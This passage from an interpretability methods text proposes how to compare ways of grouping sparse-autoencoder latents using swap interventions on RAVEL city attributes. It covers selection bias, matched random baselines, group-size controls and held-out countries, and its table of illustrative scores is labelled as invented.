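No published study appears to compare several grouping criteria using the same interchange test. Among the closest attempts, the five-measure comparison in Llama 3.1 had no interventions, the module experiments in Gemma 2 used steering instead of swaps, and the weekday edits in Mistral relied on labelled positions. The benchmarks run proper swaps but use supervision to select latents.

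The RAVEL cities would suit such a study because they come with questions about attributes that an edit should leave unchanged. The edit could target country, with continent and language as the attributes to keep. The study would group features from the same SAE, at the same layer of the same model, separately by decoder angle, shared subspace, co-activation, mutual exclusivity and shared meta-latents. It would always make the edit at the last token of the city's name.

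A clustering algorithm may return a thousand groups without labeling which one represents "country". Choosing the group with the best swap score on training pairs is acceptable if the final score comes from other pairs, but it gives every method a thousand chances to succeed. If the true quality of random groups had a standard deviation of two points, the best of a thousand would typically be about six points above their average. The random baseline should therefore also be the best of a thousand groups.

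Groups should also be the same size, since adding latents tends to raise Cause and lower Iso. The simplest solution is to build groups of, say, 20, 50 and 200 latents with every criterion and report both scores at each size. Edits can still differ in size when groups have the same number of latents, because some latents have much higher activations, so the study should also report the average length of the added vector.

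The latents in a random control group should fire on city names as often as the members of the proposed group do. Otherwise, the proposed group can score higher on Cause merely because swapping it edits more active latents. In an SAE with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, an unmatched random group of 50 contains only 0.2 active latents on an average token (50 × 64 / 16,384). Swapping it usually does nothing, so almost any real group would score higher.

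Three further comparisons would help locate the cause of a poor result. The table gives invented overall scores.

| Edit at the city's name | Score |
|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 85 |
| Mask over the SAE's latents, trained on swaps | 72 |
| Group from the criterion under test | 64 |
| Best single latent for each country | 62 |
| Random group with matched firing rates | 52 |

Here the SAE accounts for the 13-point gap between DAS and the mask, since the activation contains the information but training found no selection of latents that isolated it. The criterion accounts for the next eight points. The group barely improves on one latent per country, so most of its members add little. In steering, Deng and colleagues' country modules also outperformed single latents only modestly.

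The study should also hold out whole attribute values. RAVEL's test on new entities holds out cities, but a held-out French city still has a country that appeared in training. A stricter test would remove every city in, for example, Japan and Kenya from the training pairs, then evaluate swaps into and out of those countries.

This would put the trained mask at a disadvantage. If no training pair involves Japan, a latent that fires only for Japan is inactive in every source and base input. Including it doesn't change the answers, so a penalty on group size removes it. DAS would do better only if the direction for Japan lies largely in the subspace it learned from other countries. An automatic criterion can still include the latent, because in ordinary text the latent may fire together with a general country latent, or may not fire when the latents for China and France do. An automatic group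 could therefore outperform a supervised one on held-out values.
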